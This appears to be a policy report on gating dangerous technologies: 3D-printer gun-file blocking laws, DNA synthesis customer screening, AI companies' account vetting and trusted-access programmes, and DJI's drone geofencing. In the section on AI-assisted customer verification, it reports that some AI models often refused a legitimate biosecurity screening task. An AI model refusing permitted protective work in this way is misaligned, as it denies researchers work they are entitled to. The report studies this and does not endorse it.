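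Governor Gavin Newsom signed a more cautious version on 26 September 2026. GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026) reproduces the final text, which makes any requirements depend on ASTM International, an organisation that writes technical standards for industry. If ASTM publishes a standard that shows the technology is feasible, the justice department has two years to issue its own requirements, which apply to sales a year later. If ASTM has not published a standard by 1 July 2029, the department can stop looking for one.

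In June, the Public Safety Committee's staff had information that ASTM would publish the standards relevant to California's 3D printing law a few months before September 2028. If it does, and California uses all the time the law allows, the law's requirement would begin in about 2031. Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, therefore seems too confident in arguing that reliable detection is impossible, so ASTM will never issue a standard and the law is "effectively neutered".

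| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who sets the standard | When sales rules would begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York budget law | In law | An expert working group, then state officials | About 2029, or later if the group finds blocking infeasible |
| Washington HB 2321 | Dead | The state attorney general | After 1 July 2027, had it passed |
| California AB 2047 | In law | ASTM International, then the state justice department | About 2031 if ASTM publishes in 2028; possibly never |

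### The case for blocking

Supporters of these laws want to reduce the number of "ghost guns", which are hard for police to trace because they have no serial numbers. Police submitted about 1,600 privately made guns recovered in crimes to federal authorities in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, according to US Department of Justice figures reported in *First-of-its-kind law in New York* (Lieb, 2026). Between those years, according to States Newsroom, investigators linked such guns to 1,692 homicide-related offences.

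These figures show a serious problem, but not how much of it comes from 3D printers. Many ghost guns are built from kits of parts, and the Justice Department's report didn't give the printed share. Everytown for Gun Safety, which sponsored California's bill, says recoveries of printed guns rose by 1,000% between 2020 and 2024, though the rise may have started from a small number. In California, the total number of ghost guns recovered as crime guns fell by 37% between 2021 and 2025, according to *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026). Printed guns could still have become more common during that time if kit guns declined faster.

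The best argument for blocking is that it doesn't have to stop everyone. In *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, Farrar describes supporters' bet that a small obstacle will discourage most would-be gun makers. A curious teenager who downloads a popular design may well give up if the printer blocks it. Arresting someone after they have made a gun is a poor substitute, because police may never trace the gun to its maker.

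Everytown's own examples only partly fit this argument. In one, police arrested a San Jose teenager with two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished guns. An error message is unlikely to stop someone who has made that many, although a refusal on the first attempt might have had more effect. No state has yet required the technology, so there is no evidence of how many people it would deter.

The Association of 3D Printing supports both states' legislation, but its executive chairman, Bill Decker, told Lieb that criminals would get round it and called it "more of a political statement than anything else".

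### General-purpose machines and surveillance

The security writer Bruce Schneier thinks the idea fails for a more general reason. In *3D Printer Surveillance* (2026), he compares it to digital rights management, the software companies use to stop people from copying films and music. Both try to prevent a general-purpose machine from doing one specific thing while its owner has full possession of it. Weinberg makes a similar point about 3D printers, which developed from open-source projects and whose owners expect to be able to modify them.

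The Columbia test addresses only part of this objection. Although a printer doesn't understand what it is making, it may still be able to recognise a known conversion device. But an accurate detector is little use if the owner can remove it, and the researchers tested only the detector. As with the locks on DJI's drones, the restriction's effectiveness depends on how determined the owner is.

Digital-rights groups also object to the scanning itself. A coalition that opposed AB 2047 argued that printers lack the computing power to run the comparison, so companies would have to send files to their own servers. The printer's maker could then inspect every print job, including those for medical devices and protest equipment. EFF calls the proposal surveillance in *We Can Still Stop California's 3D Printer Surveillance Scheme* (2026). Weinberg compares it to making phone companies monitor every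 call to prevent bank fraud.

Mandatory cloud scanning would be difficult to reconcile with offline printing, or with Bambu Lab's promise not to analyse customers' files without their permission.

The check may not need a server. The Columbia researchers ran everything on a laptop, and their three successful detectors took roughly a twentieth to an eighth of a second per file. A slicer on the owner's computer could run the same check and keep the design private. The printer would then have to reject jobs from unapproved slicers. Bambu Lab's customers complained about this kind of restriction when the company limited third-party software.

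Like DJI's geofencing, a check that runs entirely on the owner's computer could block misuse without the maker learning of it. The New York and California laws require printers to block certain files but don't require them to report attempts to print those files. To detect misuse, a company would need to receive at least an alert, which would make the surveillance objection much stronger.

Scanning files locally doesn't prevent the list of forbidden objects from growing. Farrar reports no current plans to extend the list beyond guns, but mentions fears that governments could add protest symbols, or that companies could use it against spare parts and fan art. These fears are speculative but reasonable, because adding an item to an existing list is much easier than persuading a legislature to require scanning in the first place.

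### The comparison with banknotes

According to Weinberg, people often cite the systems that stop ordinary printers from printing money as a successful model. Many banknotes carry a pattern that colour copiers and some image-editing programs can recognise. The machine looks for this pattern, which was added for that purpose, so it doesn't have to judge whether a picture looks like money or what the user plans to do with it.

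Gun parts have no such mark, and people who publish designs for untraceable guns have no reason to add one. Each currency also has a single issuer, which can put the pattern on all new notes and tell manufacturers what to look for, whereas gun designs come from many people who don't need permission to publish. New York's library is an attempt to make up for this, but it can contain only designs that somebody has found.

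It is less clear whether 3D printers have too many manufacturers for detection to work. Weinberg suggests that whatever success banknote detection has comes from a fairly small number of companies making ordinary printers and strongly discouraging modification. The 3D printer industry is less concentrated, and people can build their own machines from parts. Still, in June 2026 twenty US prosecutors wrote to Bambu Lab, Creality and Flashforge, urging them to block gun parts voluntarily, according to Boulder County's *Prosecutors Against Gun Violence’ Calls On 3D-Printer Companies* (2026). If most beginners buy from companies like these, an agreement among them could reach many of the casual users whom supporters hope to stop.

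A forged banknote also has to look like a real one to be accepted, so the forger has to copy the design that the machine recognises. A gun part only has to work, so its shape can vary more. Conversion devices probably vary the least, because they have to fit a particular factory-made pistol. This may help explain why the Columbia detectors did so well. A law that covered only these devices would be more likely to work than one that covered every major gun component.

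## Know-your-customer checks

A know-your-customer check examines the buyer rather than the product. A vaccine laboratory and a terrorist could order the same fragment of a virus, and a seller can't tell them apart by checking the order against a list of dangerous sequences. The term comes from banking and covers several questions that a company has to answer with different evidence.

### Identity, legitimacy and need

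A DNA synthesis company needs to know whether customers are who they say they are, whether they and their institution do legitimate scientific work, and whether they need the sequence they ordered. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compares four sets of guidance from 2024, written by the US and UK governments, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and the International Organization for Standardization. All four recommend verifying every customer's identity, but checking legitimacy and need only when an order contains a sequence of concern.

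A customer can pass some of these checks and fail others. A well-known virologist at a real university may have no reason to order the gene for a plant toxin. A start-up may have a good reason to order it but be too new to prove that it is a genuine company. An impostor using the virologist's name would cite a respectable institution and perhaps a plausible project, but would be lying about their identity.

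A customer who passes all three checks can still misuse the product. A genuine scientist may decide to cause harm later, or may not know what the work is ultimately for, as most of the researchers at Biopreparat did not.

### What a DNA company asks

An ordinary order involves hardly more questions than any online shop would ask. IBBIS, where two of the three researchers work, publishes a form on which new customers give their name, contact details, delivery address and institution. The company checks the name against government watchlists, confirms that the email address works and matches the institution, and looks up the delivery address on a map. Most customers never order anything dangerous, so IBBIS tried to keep this stage quick.

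If the order contains a sequence of concern, the IBBIS guidance adds several steps:

1. The company confirms the customer's identity more thoroughly, for example with a video call, a commercial identity service or a government-issued document.
2. It asks for evidence that the customer is a working scientist, such as publications, a grant or a licence to handle regulated pathogens.
3. The customer explains what the sequence is for, and the company considers whether the explanation fits the customer's other work.
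4. A biosafety officer at the customer's institution signs to confirm that the institution has approved the project. If there is no such officer, the company looks for at least two other signs that the institution is sound, such as legal registration and a record of work in the life sciences.
5. The company finds out whether the order needs a permit or an export licence, and then ships it, refuses it or asks for more information.

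The purpose of the order is the hardest part to check. DNA companies told Carter and colleagues that customers often write only "research purposes". A detailed answer may not be much more useful, because few people know enough biology to judge it. At one workshop, a participant with a doctorate in biomedical engineering tried to assess sequences from a citrus disease, a malaria parasite and a dangerous strain of *E. coli*, among others, and came away with "new appreciation for the other side". IBBIS would therefore rather rely on a biosafety officer, who already knows the project. But the officer may be hard to reach while an impatient customer waits, and an approval rarely lists every sequence the project will need.

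Several of these checks also work badly for honest customers. Most countries have no sanctions list of their own, and innocent people share names with people on the existing lists, especially once names are transliterated from another script. DNA companies told Carter and colleagues that scientists at respected universities in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use private email accounts. An early version of the IBBIS form required a biosafety sign-off from every established institution, until IBBIS learned that some highly reputable laboratories, including ones funded by the Institut Pasteur, have no formal approval process. Some DNA companies disliked the word "legitimacy" because they thought customers would be offended at having to prove it.

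The buyer may not be the user, either. Some businesses buy DNA for other people, so the guidance says a supplier should ask whether the customer is a third party. If so, the third party should confirm that it has verified the person who will use the DNA, which means the supplier depends on a check it didn't carry out.

### NIST's twelve orders

In June 2025 NIST tried to buy three plasmids (small rings of DNA) containing fragments of the mpox and smallpox viruses for its work on diagnostic tests. The first supplier noticed the smallpox sequence and investigated NIST before going further. NIST then placed the same order with other suppliers, sometimes asking for plain fragments instead of plasmids. Suppliers asked questions about nine of the twelve orders and let the other three through without follow-up.

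The three orders may have been filled for innocent reasons. A supplier may have recognised the sequence but also recognised NIST, a US government laboratory, as a legitimate customer, or its software may have examined the fragments and classed them as safe. NIST's third explanation, which is much less reassuring, is that the supplier didn't screen for sequences of concern at all. This was lawful because screening was voluntary. NIST doesn't say how many of the three orders each explanation accounts for, and a customer who receives the DNA can't tell which one applies.

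This result seems much better than the one from the MIT exercise at least partly because the two exercises counted different things. NIST counted the suppliers that asked questions, while the MIT exercise counted the providers that shipped the material, which nearly all of them did. The suppliers that questioned NIST went on to provide the DNA, as they should have for a government laboratory with a good reason to want it, so a count of shipments would have made them look careless too.

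Twelve orders is also a small sample. Even if NIST had picked them at random from the whole market, the true share of such orders that lead to questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 91%. And because NIST was telling the truth, the exercise did not test whether suppliers would notice a false answer.

### AI and human screeners

Customer checks cost far more than sequence checks. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) cites British estimates of £0.95 per gene-length order for checking the customer and £0.10 for checking the sequence. When the software flags an order, the customer check rises to £73 and the sequence check to £0.53. The imaginary company that flagged about 20,000 of its million orders would therefore spend nearly £1.5 million investigating customers, almost all of them innocent.

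Much of that work is looking things up, so Acelas and colleagues tested whether AI models could do it. They paired profiles of 41 actual life scientists with imaginary orders for proteins of concern. The screeners had to confirm the customer's workplace, the type of institution and whether the email address belonged to it, and to check both customer and institution against sanctions lists. They also looked for earlier work related to the order. Some of the scientists worked at institutions on a US sanctions list, so the test included real problems to find.

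The best AI system was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with access to sanctions and publication databases. It decided correctly whether to raise a flag 90.2% of the time, compared with 89.0% for two human experts. There were four such decisions for each of 41 customers, so the difference is about two decisions out of 164. The AI system cost $1.18 per customer and the humans $14.04. Almost all of the $1.18 paid for a person to read the AI's report and decide what to do with the order.

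Some of the models the researchers wanted to test, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, often refused the task on biosecurity grounds, even though the check was meant to prevent biological misuse.

The comparison probably favors the AI. The two human screeners were co-authors of the study rather than trained staff from a DNA company, and the researchers had put more effort into refining the AI's instructions than into preparing the humans. With 41 customers, the study could reliably detect only a difference of roughly 10 percentage points or more. The cost figures cover only the first decision. They leave out writing to the customer for documents and checking the reply, which an AI may not make much cheaper.

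The study's main test measured how well a screener can confirm accurate details. Every profile belonged to a genuine researcher, so the test didn't show how well a screener can detect an impostor. The researchers also ran a small side test with one invented customer. All ten AI set-ups caught most of the warning signs, but eight were misled about the customer's institution. One case can't establish an error rate, but it is a good reason to follow the researchers' advice and leave the final decision to a person.

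Acelas and colleagues also found that error rates varied between countries. When the AI systems checked Chinese customers' email addresses, they missed a problem in 15% of all checks, compared with under 5% elsewhere, mostly because they let reputable scientists use personal accounts. They made the fewest errors with European customers, who may be better documented in the English-language sources that screeners search. Error rates were surprisingly high when the systems checked where US customers worked, with 10% missed flags and 10% false flags, but the sample included only six Americans.

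A company could make the email check more consistent by flagging every personal address. This would catch more of what the study counted as errors, but most of the extra questions would go to honest scientists in places where personal addresses are normal. The study may also understate the problem, because it could include only people with a public record of publications, patents or jobs. A screener will find much less about students, laboratory technicians and employees of secretive start-ups, who also buy DNA.

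### Fraudulent accounts and distillation

A DNA company can usually call the laboratory that placed a suspicious order, but an AI company often has only a customer's email address and payment card details.

*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude without permission. According to Anthropic, the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the model. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an enthusiastic programmer might also reach. By September, Anthropic was reporting much larger numbers, especially for Alibaba.

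| Company | Exchanges disclosed in February 2026 | Exchanges disclosed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
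| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure given |

The two columns cover different periods, so they don't give a growth rate, and Anthropic may also have become better at finding this activity. Anthropic competes with all of these companies and has published only part of its evidence. However, it says it attributed each campaign with high confidence, and that in some of the February cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own services.

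Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so none of these companies should have been customers. The rule was hard to enforce because Anthropic had to know who was behind each of thousands of accounts.

### Why an account is not a person

Many of the accounts belonged to resellers, which buy access to a model and pass it on. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 of these resellers, known as relays, that offered OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 or both. A relay forwards the user's request to a model and returns the answer. If the request goes to Anthropic, for example, Anthropic sees the account that forwarded it but not the person who wrote it.

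People use relays because they are cheaper, accept more convenient payment methods or offer models unavailable where the user lives. Some of these users are breaking the maker's rules about supported regions, but most of their reasons have nothing to do with weapons or fraud. Relay traffic is therefore fairly good evidence of unauthorised resale but rather poor evidence of more serious misuse.

The users don't know much about the relay either. Wu and colleagues found that nine of the 20 relays gave different answers from the official service for at least one model. A separate audit, *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), found that 7 of 28 connections offered by such services did not behave like the model advertised. A relay can save money by secretly using a cheaper model, so a person who believes they are a customer of Anthropic or OpenAI may not be using that company's model.

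People can also misuse a product without knowing they are using it. Anthropic reports that Moonshot, which makes a model called Kimi, secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers. It sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. One of these customers, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, wanted Kimi to check footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras for abnormal behaviour by the person being tracked. This user had not lied to Anthropic and did not know it was involved.

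A single reseller account can hide very different users. A dozen or more customers sharing one such account exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them used Claude to write a complete grant application in about an hour, for research at a state-linked laboratory on how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The stated aim was to weaken the virus, and Anthropic's classifiers allowed the work. Whether that was right depended partly on who the scientist was, but Anthropic could have traced the account only to the reseller.

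A check on the account holder also fails if somebody else takes over the account. Customers' software identifies itself to an AI company with an API key, which works much like a password. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, criminals stole several keys during break-ins and used one for roughly three weeks. In that time they broke into a French retail chain and continued an attack on a nonprofit, among other things. Anthropic could not have detected the criminals by checking the identity of the key's rightful owner, however thoroughly.

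A maker can look for signs that a key has been stolen, because the thief probably won't use the model in the same way as the owner. The owner may also notice an unexpected bill. In this case, neither sign led anyone to stop the misuse in time to protect the retail chain.

### What bans achieved

Banning accounts disrupted these operations, but often not for long. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. After Anthropic banned the first of Alibaba's two main groups of accounts, which had nearly 5,000, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second.

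The operator of the chikungunya platform returned within days of the May 2026 ban, even though Anthropic had also worked with partners to take down the networks that connected the platform to Claude. Within weeks the operator was using subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform again. Claude also helped edit more documents about the virus research.

Bans still have some value because they use up the operator's time and money, and each replacement account gives investigators another chance to learn how the group works. Anthropic learned from activity after the May ban that the chikungunya project had gone beyond a funding proposal. It now tries to work out which organisation is behind a group of suspicious accounts instead of banning them one at a time. But banning an account keeps a person out only if the company can recognise them when they come back.

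Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups in February. It can now also require users to prove their identity if it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. This kind of second check helps most with rare misuse, because a person's documents are different evidence from their pattern of use. It also spares most honest customers the inconvenience of proving their identity. Anthropic has not published how many people it has asked for identification, how many failed or how many of those were innocent.

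### Trusted access

Anthropic and OpenAI now reserve some of their models' most sensitive abilities for customers they have vetted. These customers have to provide evidence before getting access, whereas companies usually give access first and wait for something suspicious.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the restricted model Mythos 5.2 and the publicly available Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards that block or limit its help in risky areas of biology and computer security. Vetted security professionals and life scientists can apply to use Mythos, so proving their identity mostly changes which tasks they can use the model for.

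Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access for security work, which became available in October 2026.

| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming security flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems to test them | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer |
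| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only, up to 25 users | None; reviewed with the US government |

The checks correspond to the three questions a DNA company asks. Individuals prove their identity with a government-issued photo ID and sometimes a live picture of their face. Organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number, and those that want Red Team Access must also provide evidence of competence, such as professional accreditation or a report from an earlier test. To show need, every applicant describes the work, and applicants for Specialized Access also explain what they can't do at the level below.

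The programme also addresses some of the ways that people other than the approved owner can end up using an account. Approval normally covers only an organisation's own security work. Using the access to serve customers requires separate permission, which Anthropic doesn't yet give for products that let customers write their own requests to the model. Anthropic also requires participants to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will no longer accept long-lived keys for Defense Access. A key that expired after a week would have been useless for most of the three weeks in the ShinyHunters case, unless the thieves had also stolen its replacement.

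Anthropic still looks for misuse by customers it has vetted. By default, it keeps data from everyone in the programme for this purpose, although some customers are exempt. It also forbids certain activities at every level, including extortion and causing physical damage.

OpenAI began its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. It started with automated identity checks and then added higher levels for people who could show that they worked in cyber defence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. SecurityBrief reported that OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and giving those at the highest levels GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model with fewer restrictions on security work. An organisation's answers on the application form become part of its contract with OpenAI.

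OpenAI gives trusted access for biology research only to organisations. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants to show who they are, that they belong to the organisation and that their research fits its mission. A weapons laboratory might meet all of these conditions, because research that fits its mission could still be harmful. The organisation must also name somebody responsible for insider threats, give employees a way to report misconduct, and tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. These duties address a weakness of any initial check, since a person who passes it may later decide to misuse the access or share it with a colleague. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's most capable model for biology, has a separate application.

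This is broader than OpenAI's earlier *Life science research special access program*, which was open only to selected institutions that already had service agreements with the company. Even those institutions could not get help with making weapons.

### Whom trusted access shuts out

An independent security researcher can get Defense Access from Anthropic but can't apply for the higher levels, however skilled they are. A small testing company without a recognised accreditation must have existed for at least a year and employ at least two testers with professional certificates. A biologist without an institution can't join OpenAI's biology programme. The same kinds of people struggle with DNA companies' checks. In both cases, this is because companies find it easier to verify an institution than a person, and an old institution than a new one.

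How much someone loses without access to a restricted model depends on their work. Anthropic reports that on one set of scientific research tasks, the public Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and the restricted Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and that safeguards account for the gap. Scientists in most fields would hardly notice the difference. But in August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* acknowledged that Fable models would block professional queries about biology and drug development, leaving researchers in those fields with the less capable Opus models. Anthropic was then enrolling the first participants in a life sciences programme it had set up with the US government, and scientists can now apply to join.

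Access can also depend on politics. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June after the US government barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later the government allowed Mythos 5 back for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. On the same day OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the Trump administration, while objecting that this should not become "the long-term default". Both restrictions were temporary. A nationality rule is simple to apply, but it excludes an enormous number of honest people and does not stop citizens who mean harm.

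AI companies also have a financial interest in who gets access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described organisations spending two months lobbying Anthropic for access to the first Mythos model, which by June had reached more than 200 companies and governments. A security company that gets the strongest model early may gain an advantage over its competitors, and restricted access lets AI companies earn money from abilities they consider too dangerous to sell openly. This financial interest is a reason to have somebody else examine the companies' decisions, even if the checks are sincere.

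### How well vetting works

There is very little public evidence on whether vetting customers works. Anthropic says in its September report that it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or the earlier Mythos Preview, and none of the report's other misuse cases involved a Mythos model. Vetting may have prevented misuse, but only a few hundred carefully chosen organisations had access to these models, while the whole public had access to Anthropic's others. With so few users, there might have been no cases even if the vetting had added nothing.

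Neither company seems to have published how many applicants it has refused, how many refusals were mistakes, or how many approved customers later misused their access. Without those numbers, outsiders can't estimate the checks' sensitivity or false-positive rate. The AI companies could commission an exercise like NIST's, in which a trusted tester submits genuine and invented applications. The exercise should also include impostors, since neither NIST's orders nor the main test by Acelas and colleagues included them.

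## Firmware locks and the record of DJI's geofencing

For more than ten years, DJI used a firmware lock, a restriction built into a device's software, to keep its drones away from airports, prisons and other sensitive places. New York and California want 3D printers to block the printing of gun parts, and that block would also be a firmware lock.

A firmware lock can block a flight without the maker learning of it, so it does not by itself detect misuse. Even if DJI had received a report of every refusal, the reports would have been weak evidence of misuse, because many of the pilots did not know they were in a restricted area. The lock responded to a drone's location, not its pilot's intent, so it could stop an airline from inspecting its own aircraft but could not stop a burglar from filming a warehouse outside the restricted zones.

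A lock's success is also hard to measure, since a flight that never happens leaves nothing for anyone to count.

### From satellite position to refusal

When a drone's satellite position fell inside a zone on its stored map, the effect depended on the type of zone. *Evaluating Small UAS Operations and National Airspace System Interference Using AeroScope* (Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues, 2019) describes the four types that DJI was using in 2018.

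| Zone | What the pilot met | How the pilot could still fly |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A message in the app | By carrying on |
| Enhanced warning | A message, and a drone that would not fly at first | By overriding the restriction in the app |
| Authorization | A message, and a drone that would not fly at first | By unlocking the zone with a verified DJI account |
| Restricted | A message, and a drone that would not fly | Only by arrangement with DJI |

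The restricted zone at an airport had an inner circle where drones could not take off or fly. Outside the circle, drones could fly below a ceiling that started at 20 metres and rose with distance from the airport.

Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights over Airports* quotes DJI's description of what happened when a drone reached the edge of a restricted zone. The drone slowed and hovered. If it still got inside, it landed automatically, and the pilot could steer it sideways as it descended but could not make it climb.

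DJI also added temporary zones around events such as wildfires and stadium matches. The temporary zones were less reliable than the permanent ones because a drone could apply a new restriction only after receiving the updated map.

### How the restrictions grew

DJI introduced its first no-fly zones in 2013, around airports, when small consumer drones were new and there were few rules for them. In January 2015 one of its Phantom drones crashed on the White House grounds, and DJI responded by blocking flights in the Washington area. It could block drones it had already sold because the lock was software.

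In November 2015 DJI announced the system that let verified users unlock some zones. DJI acted voluntarily, but it had a commercial reason. After drones flew close to airliners in New York that summer, Senator Chuck Schumer had introduced a bill to require geofencing in every drone sold in the United States. A lawyer told Leswing that voluntary measures might "hold off on draconian legislation". The bill stalled, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airspace, still doesn't require manufacturers to include geofencing.

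In 2017 DJI extended its no-fly zones to parts of Iraq and Syria, where Islamic State was using small commercial drones as weapons. Such a restriction applies equally to journalists and aid workers with the same drone.

By then there was also an open trade in modified drones and in products that removed DJI's restrictions. DJI discouraged modification and issued software updates to counter it, but a former member of a counter-drone team writes in Commercial UAV News that ways around the lock continued to exist. Pilots who asked DJI to unlock a zone had to identify themselves and say where they wanted to fly. Pilots with modified drones could fly there without telling DJI anything, so its records of flights in sensitive places mostly covered customers who followed its rules.

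### DJI drones and AeroScope in Ukraine

In 2017 DJI also unveiled AeroScope, a receiver that picks up the radio link between a DJI drone and its controller. It shows the drone's serial number, position, height and speed, and the pilot's location. Airports, prisons and similar customers used it to watch for nearby drones. AeroScope could detect a flight that the lock had failed to prevent, but the customer did the monitoring, not DJI.

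When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, both countries had receivers for AeroScope, DJI's system for detecting misuse of its drones, according to DroneXL's *DJI accused of limiting use of Aeroscope for Ukrainian military*. Ukraine's supporters accused DJI of restricting Ukraine's use of the system, while Russian forces allegedly used theirs to find Ukrainian drone pilots and attack them. DJI denied restricting anyone and said that it had "never anticipated" wartime use. Pilots were also at risk from people without an AeroScope, because DJI drones sold from 2017 to 2022 broadcast the pilot's location without encryption, according to NVD's *CVE-2022-29945*, an entry in the US government's database of security flaws.

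Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, also accused the Russian military of using DJI products to guide missiles, which DJI called "complete nonsense". According to Fortune (2022), DJI offered to ground all its drones in Ukraine by geofencing the country. This would have affected both Ukrainian and Russian forces, because the geofence could not distinguish between their drones. Ukraine was relying on volunteers with consumer drones, so the geofence might well have hurt it more than Russia.

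DJI suspended sales to Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but both armies kept using its drones. Hunterbrook reported in January 2025 that the Mavic 3 Pro, which anyone could buy in an American electronics shop, was heavily used in Ukraine for reconnaissance and for dropping grenades. DJI launched that model a year after the suspension, so the drones must have reached the front through other buyers.

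DJI stopped making AeroScope in March 2023. PetaPixel's *AeroScope Discontinued* (2023) notes that most of the bad publicity had died down by mid-2022, and that DJI was still promoting the system that August.

### The end of mandatory blocking

DJI withdrew the lock in stages. DJI (2024) announced on 4 January 2024 that it would begin replacing its own zones with official maps in ten European countries, including the UK, France and Germany. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June, and the remaining countries under the European Union's aviation safety agency in January 2025.

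According to DJI (2025), its restricted zones in the United States became enhanced warning zones on 13 January 2025. In these zones, the app alerts the pilot but the drone's software no longer blocks the flight. DJI began making the same change in the rest of the world on 17 November 2025, starting with consumer and business drones and continuing with agricultural ones in December (DJI, 2025). It planned to close its unlocking service in early 2026.

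Pilots no longer have to tell DJI where they want to fly, because there are no zones left to unlock. Unlocking requests were one of the few ways DJI learned about flights in sensitive areas, usually before they happened. The company therefore gave up some of its ability to detect misuse along with its ability to prevent it, although the pilots who applied rarely posed a risk.

### DJI's reasons

DJI mainly argues that the pilot is responsible for a flight and that regulators have built their rules on this principle. In a statement defending the American change, DJI calls geofencing "an educational - not an enforcement - tool" that made sense when consumer drones were new. Regulators had more than ten years to make it compulsory but chose other measures.

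The description is hard to accept for the restricted zones, because preventing a drone from taking off enforces a rule, whereas an on-screen message educates the pilot. In 2015 DJI itself said its drones would "by default, not fly into or take off in" sensitive locations.

DJI is more convincing about the problems geofencing caused for legitimate pilots. The FAA's automated system, LAANC, can approve a flight near an airport almost instantly, but the drone still wouldn't fly in a restricted zone until someone at DJI had reviewed a separate application. DroneDJ's *DJI's global drone geofencing update puts pilots in charge* (2025) reports that pilots with official clearance, including some who worked for emergency services, could wait hours or days. DJI's map also followed an international standard for airports that did not always match the FAA's, so the lock sometimes produced false positives,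 blocking flights that were legal.

DJI may have been able to fix these problems and still block flights. It now uses official maps, which should fix the mismatch, and it could have tried to connect its unlocking service to the FAA's approvals. That connection would have cost money, though, and no law required DJI to build it or required competitors to offer any lock.

DJI also argues that pilots and regulations have improved since 2013. Some evidence from Daytona Beach, Florida, supports this. Embry-Riddle's *Most Drones in Controlled Airspace Lack FAA Approval* describes a 2019 study in which researchers could match only 19 of the flights they detected around the airport, or 7%, to a LAANC approval. In the FAA-funded *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis*, Wallace, Rice and colleagues (2025) matched 53% of the flights they detected there in 2024. However, the later study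 used receivers that pick up only drones broadcasting Remote ID, and pilots who obey that rule may be more likely to obey others.

### The critics

Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, objected that there was "substantial evidence" that geofencing had made aviation safer. He was particularly concerned about pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. The operator-responsibility argument is weakest for these pilots, since the threat of a fine can't deter someone who doesn't know a flight is illegal. Pilots can also remain legally responsible for their flights when a drone has geofencing, just as drivers remain responsible for speeding when a car has a speed limiter.

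Some critics suspected that DJI was retaliating against the US government, which was considering a ban on its drones. DJI denied this, and the timing supports its denial, because the change had begun in Europe a year earlier.

The timing of the American change was nevertheless unfortunate, because four days earlier, on 9 January 2025, a small DJI drone had hit a Canadian firefighting aircraft over the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. The collision damaged the wing and grounded the aircraft for several days. According to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025), the drone weighed less than 250 grams and may not have been broadcasting an identity, so the FBI had to find the pilot by other means.

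The collision happened before DJI removed the lock, though critics used it to illustrate the danger of drones without geofencing. The FAA had temporarily closed the airspace, and the drone flew anyway, possibly because it had not received the new restriction. DroneXL (2026) reports that the pilot's lawyers argued that geofencing had failed to stop him. He still pleaded guilty, and DroneDJ reports that he received 14 days in prison, 30 days of home detention and a $156,000 fine.

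The case is therefore an argument against both removing the lock and relying on it. Pilots who expect their drones to stop them from doing anything dangerous may not check the rules themselves.

### Careless, impatient and determined pilots

The lock probably worked best on careless pilots. The former counter-drone officer recalls dozens of occasions when the team's sensors detected a DJI drone in protected airspace and the team saw the pilot switching the equipment off and on, apparently trying to work out why the motors wouldn't start. DJI's lock delayed takeoff long enough for police to find the pilot. This is one person's recollection, but delaying takeoff has a real advantage over shooting down or jamming a drone, which can endanger people nearby.

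The best measurements come from Wallace and colleagues, who put an AeroScope on the roof of a building in Tampa, Florida, for 19 days in February and March 2018 and analysed 258 detections of 77 drones. None was in a restricted zone and only two were in authorization zones, but half of the detections (129) were in enhanced warning zones, where the pilot only had to override the restriction in the app. They concluded that geofencing works only if it actually restricts the flight. Another Embry-Riddle study, near Daytona Beach, came to the same conclusion, according to AVweb's *ERAU Study Finds Drone Collision Risks Near Airports*.

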